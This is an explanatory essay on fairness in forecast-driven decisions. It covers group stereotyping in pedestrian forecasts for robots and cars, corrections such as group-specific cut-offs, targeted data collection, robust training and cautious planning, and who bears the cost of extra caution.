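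It also matters who makes the decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) found that when a person decides with the help of a forecast, leaving group information out of the forecast may fail to reduce the final disparities and may even increase them. In the paper's experiment, forecasts that used gender-specific information reduced the average gap between men and women. One plausible reason is that people who get a forecast without gender information add their own assumptions about gender.

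So there is no good general rule for whether to ignore a label such as age. Ignoring age probably makes a car's forecast only slightly worse for someone who is already walking, because a second of movement should get most of the weight anyway. It could make the forecast much worse for someone still standing on the kerb. Designers can test this by comparing forecasts with and without the label, separately for each group and at each stage of the encounter.

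### Correcting the decision instead

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should change only how people use a forecast, not how they make it. For example, they could set different cut-offs for different groups. In the paper's college admissions example, including race in the forecast could improve both equity and efficiency.

This keeps facts separate from values. For example, a higher penalty for hitting a frail person lowers the cut-off at which the robot waits, without changing the forecast. If the designers instead raised the forecasts for frail people to make the robot more careful, another planner that used the same forecasts for a different purpose would get false information.

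But correcting the decision is a poor substitute for correcting the stereotype. Suppose the forecasts for Anna's and Ben's groups are still 0.06 and 0.14, but everyone's true chance is 0.08. Cut-offs of 0.075 for her group and 0.175 for his would make the robot go before both. If someone later corrected the forecasts to 0.08 and left the cut-offs alone, the robot would wait for Anna and go before Ben.

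Accurate forecasts don't guarantee fair decisions either. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies a standard called sufficiency, which requires that among people who get the same decision, outcomes are equally common in every group. Suppose a robot goes ahead of people whose chance of stepping out is below the cut-off of 0.1. If the forecasts are correct, and that chance is 0.02 for these people in one group and 0.09 in another, the robot collides with the second group four and a half times as often. The paper gives an exact method for choosing the best decisions that meet the standard, but it requires knowing each person's group, and with more than two groups there may be no solution.

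Other corrections have odd side effects. According to *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022), the best rule under some fairness standards selects the people in a group whose forecasts fall below a cut-off instead of above it. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) proves that when the forecasts are imperfect, steadily relaxing a fairness requirement can move a group's cut-off back and forth. An applicant could then lose a loan and regain it as the bank relaxed the requirement.

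In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) returns to the objection he made with Abebe that many definitions of fairness accept the decision-maker's goal. He imagines a company whose algorithm passes over a Black woman for promotion because it predicts that she is more likely to have children, and an economist who declares the system unbiased because it maximises profit. Kasy thinks researchers should ask how decisions affect people's welfare, especially for those who are already worse off. This approach allows different cut-offs.

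Rambachan and colleagues, who favor correcting the decision, admit that this approach depends on forecasting the right thing. They cite an American health care algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted medical costs instead, which produced large racial disparities. The firm that controls the decision may also be unwilling to correct it. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that a forecast model's builder can guarantee fair decisions only if the decision-maker follows a fixed rule, and that independent decision-makers are much more common. A company that sells pedestrian forecasts to several carmakers can't promise that all their cars will treat people equally.

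### Collecting different data

If a model has too little data about a group, the natural remedy is to collect more. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with forecasts of which places people will visit, using phone data from about 4.9 million people in Texas. They counted a forecast as correct if the person visited at least one of the model's top 20 places in the following week.

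The data didn't include race, so accuracy for each group was estimated from census figures for each person's home area, assuming that the model was equally accurate for every group within an area. By this estimate, the model was correct for 39.0 percent of White users, 35.5 percent of Hispanic users, 34.6 percent of Asian users and 33.5 percent of Black users. The method can't detect differences in accuracy between groups living in the same area.

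To reduce the gaps, Kumar and colleagues collected training data in batches of 1,000 users and retrained the model after each batch. The chance of picking a particular user from group g was proportional to

weight = [accuracy for g × (users from g so far + 1)]^(−β)

where β (beta) sets how strongly the method favors groups with low accuracy or little data. At β = 0, every user has the same chance. Suppose the model is 50 percent accurate for a group with 599 users and 40 percent accurate for one with 99. The products are 300 and 40, so with β = 1, each remaining member of the smaller group is 7.5 times as likely to be picked. The main comparison used β = 100, which turns that ratio into 7.5^100. In practice, the method then always picks from the group with the lowest product, so the groups end up with roughly equal numbers of users as long as there are enough people to choose from.

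The method was tested in one Texas county with two models, a transformer and MetaPath2Vec, which learns from the network of users and places. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts at the end of training. The last row adds up the differences between every pair of groups.

| Group | MetaPath2Vec, β = 0 → 100 | Transformer, β = 0 → 100 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6 → 52.3 | 29.9 → 29.7 |
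| Hispanic | 48.8 → 49.3 | 27.9 → 28.0 |
| Asian | 45.0 → 47.4 | 23.8 → 24.2 |
| Black | 46.4 → 48.1 | 24.8 → 25.0 |
| Everyone | 50.1 → 50.5 | 28.1 → 28.1 |
| Sum of differences | 25.2 → 15.8 | 21.2 → 19.6 |

The differences fell by 37 percent for MetaPath2Vec but only about 8 percent for the transformer. The repair made results slightly worse for White users and somewhat lowered overall accuracy in the early batches.

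The group names in this table need some caution because Kumar and colleagues inferred them. They sorted users into four clusters by their movements and forced the cluster sizes to match the census. A user therefore counts as Black or Asian partly because of the places they visit, which is itself uncomfortably close to a stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that these labels are no substitute for real ones. They also measured only forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would get better service.

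More data from the same source can also mislead. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of judges who are biased against Black defendants and release only those who seem especially safe. The released Black defendants will then miss court less often than the released white defendants, and a model trained on the records will be too favorable to Black defendants. The same kind of error would be dangerous at a doorway. If a human operator let the robot go before people in Ben's group only when they were clearly standing still, there would be hardly any cases in the logs of those people stepping out, and a robot trained on those logs would cut in front of them.

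### Changing what training rewards

Designers can also change how training scores the forecasts. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can make forecasts worse for five wheelchair users to improve them for 95 people who walk. Minimising the error of the group with the highest error would rule out any change that made forecasts worse for wheelchair users while they were that group. But it would also allow a change that improved their forecasts by one centimetre and made everyone else's worse by ten, as long as wheelchair users still had the highest error. Minimising a weighted mixture of the average error and the worst group's error avoids this extreme, but someone has to choose the weights.

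A related method works with individuals. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, describe training on a person's counterfactual "twins". A twin is what the person's data would have been if their group had been different. In one of their examples, being a man raises education by one unit, and both being a man and having more education raise income. The twin of a man with an education of 1 and an income of 1 is then a woman with an education of 0 and an income of −2. Training takes the largest error among the twins and minimises the average of these errors over everyone:

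loss = average over people of [largest error among the person's twins]

This encourages the model to give the man and his twin the same forecast. That makes sense for a loan if discrimination is the only reason for the twin's lower income. It makes much less sense at a crossing, because the method keeps the correct answer the same for every twin. If a young man crossed in 5 seconds, the method would penalise the model for predicting 7 seconds for his older, slower twin. The method also depends on the causal model, although Ehyaei and colleagues prove limits on the error when that model has to be estimated from data.

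A less drastic change is to let people's own behavior outweigh their group sooner. On the foggy day, when the measurement error was as large as the spread among older pedestrians, one observation of a woman's speed should have had a weight of 0.5. Four independent observations together should get 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09/4) = 0.8, and nine should get 0.9. A model that still used 0.5 after nine observations would be stereotyping her. But successive camera frames are not independent, because the same fog affects them all. If the model treated thirty frames as thirty independent observations, it would overreact to a stumble. Its forecast might then fluctuate, and Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistent forecasts matter for good driving.

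### Planning for several kinds of person

A planner can also protect people whom the forecast model gets wrong. Crowe (2021), in *Researchers develop human-aware motion planning algorithm*, describes a robot from MIT that helps people put on a jacket. A screaming toddler, a frail older person and someone who tires easily will move differently, so a robot that plans for one typical person may bump into the others. The MIT robot starts with several models of how the person might react and looks for a movement that is safe under all of them. As it learns more about the person, it narrows the possibilities.

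Planning for everything a person might do can leave a robot unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The MIT team solved this by counting gentle contact as safe, because helping someone into a jacket requires touching them. Lo, Alkoby and Stone's *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces* describes a planner that assumes the worst only at moments critical to the outcome. It had no collisions in simulated tests with pedestrians who behaved differently from its forecast model. Neither project compared outcomes between groups.

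A robot can also gather information before it commits to a plan. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, the planner that prepares for several possible paths begins all its plans with the same few moves, so the car can delay choosing between them until it has seen more.

Suppose the robot at the doorway can slow down for a moment, which loses it 0.2 points but always reveals what the person will do. It then waits only for people who are about to step out, so its expected loss from slowing down is 0.2 plus the forecast probability that the person will step out. For Anna this is 0.26, compared with 0.6 for going straight ahead. For Ben it is 0.34, compared with 1 for waiting. The robot slows down for both and ends up waiting for 8 percent of each group, even though its forecasts are still wrong.

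A strong enough stereotype can prevent this. If the forecast for Anna's group were 0.02, the robot would calculate an expected loss of 0.2 for going ahead and 0.22 for slowing down, so it wouldn't slow down to look. Designers could require it to slow down for everyone when there is time. *The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (2021) similarly recommends that people selecting applicants collect more information about those from groups with lower averages instead of making less accurate predictions about everyone else.

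### Limits on unequal outcomes

Designers can also limit how much outcomes may differ between groups, as Meta's system does for housing ads. The method in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) first estimates the probability of the outcome for people in each group. It then searches for the cut-offs that give the most accurate decisions within the chosen limit. Changing the limit requires only a new search, which takes much less computation than retraining the model.

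A system can reduce a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. In Pu and colleagues' driving simulation, where children had more conflicts than adults, the car could meet a limit on the difference between the two rates by driving less carefully around adults. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows that requiring equal decision rates or equal error rates often harms the marginalised groups it is meant to help, and can leave every group worse off. For safety, it seems better to limit the rate of conflicts for each group separately, because endangering adults would not help the car meet those limits.

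### Who pays for caution?

Extra caution has drawbacks, and who bears them depends on the decision. If a delivery robot passes 1,000 people a day and waits three seconds for each, it loses 50 minutes. This delay mostly affects its owner and customers. If the robot waits only in the 5 percent of encounters where a mistake would be serious, it loses two and a half minutes.

Caution sometimes harms the people it should protect. A robot that freezes whenever it meets a wheelchair user may block the only ramp. A bank that is being cautious refuses a loan when it is unsure about the applicant. If it has less data about one group and plans for the worst, it will refuse more of that group's applicants, even if the group's members repay as often as anyone else.

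Using cautious plans only for groups the model predicts badly would make the difference in treatment permanent. Using them for everyone spreads the burden more evenly and doesn't require the robot to guess anyone's group. In some places the burden will be too great, and then it is probably better to develop faster ways to learn about the individual.

### Equal errors, unequal treatment

Many of these repairs aim to make forecasts equally accurate for every group, but equal errors can still affect groups differently, because the effect of an error depends on how close the forecast is to the planner's cut-off. Suppose people in one group have a 7 percent chance of stepping into the doorway, people in another have an 11 percent chance, and the model underestimates both by 2 points. With forecasts of 5 and 9 percent, the robot goes ahead of people in both groups, which is the right choice for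 the first group but the wrong one for the second.

A much larger error can be harmless. If a third group has a 50 percent chance of stepping out and the model predicts 30 percent, the error is ten times as large, but the robot still waits for them. An engineer who ranked the groups by forecast error would start with the third group, even though better forecasts for that group would not change what the robot does.

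*Measuring What Matters* (2025) makes the same criticism of standard measures in self-driving research, which don't account for how a forecast error affects the planner. To check a repair, an engineer could run the planner twice for each encounter, once with the forecast and once with the measured rate for similar people. Only forecast errors that change the planner's action matter, and the engineer can add up the harm they cause separately for each group.
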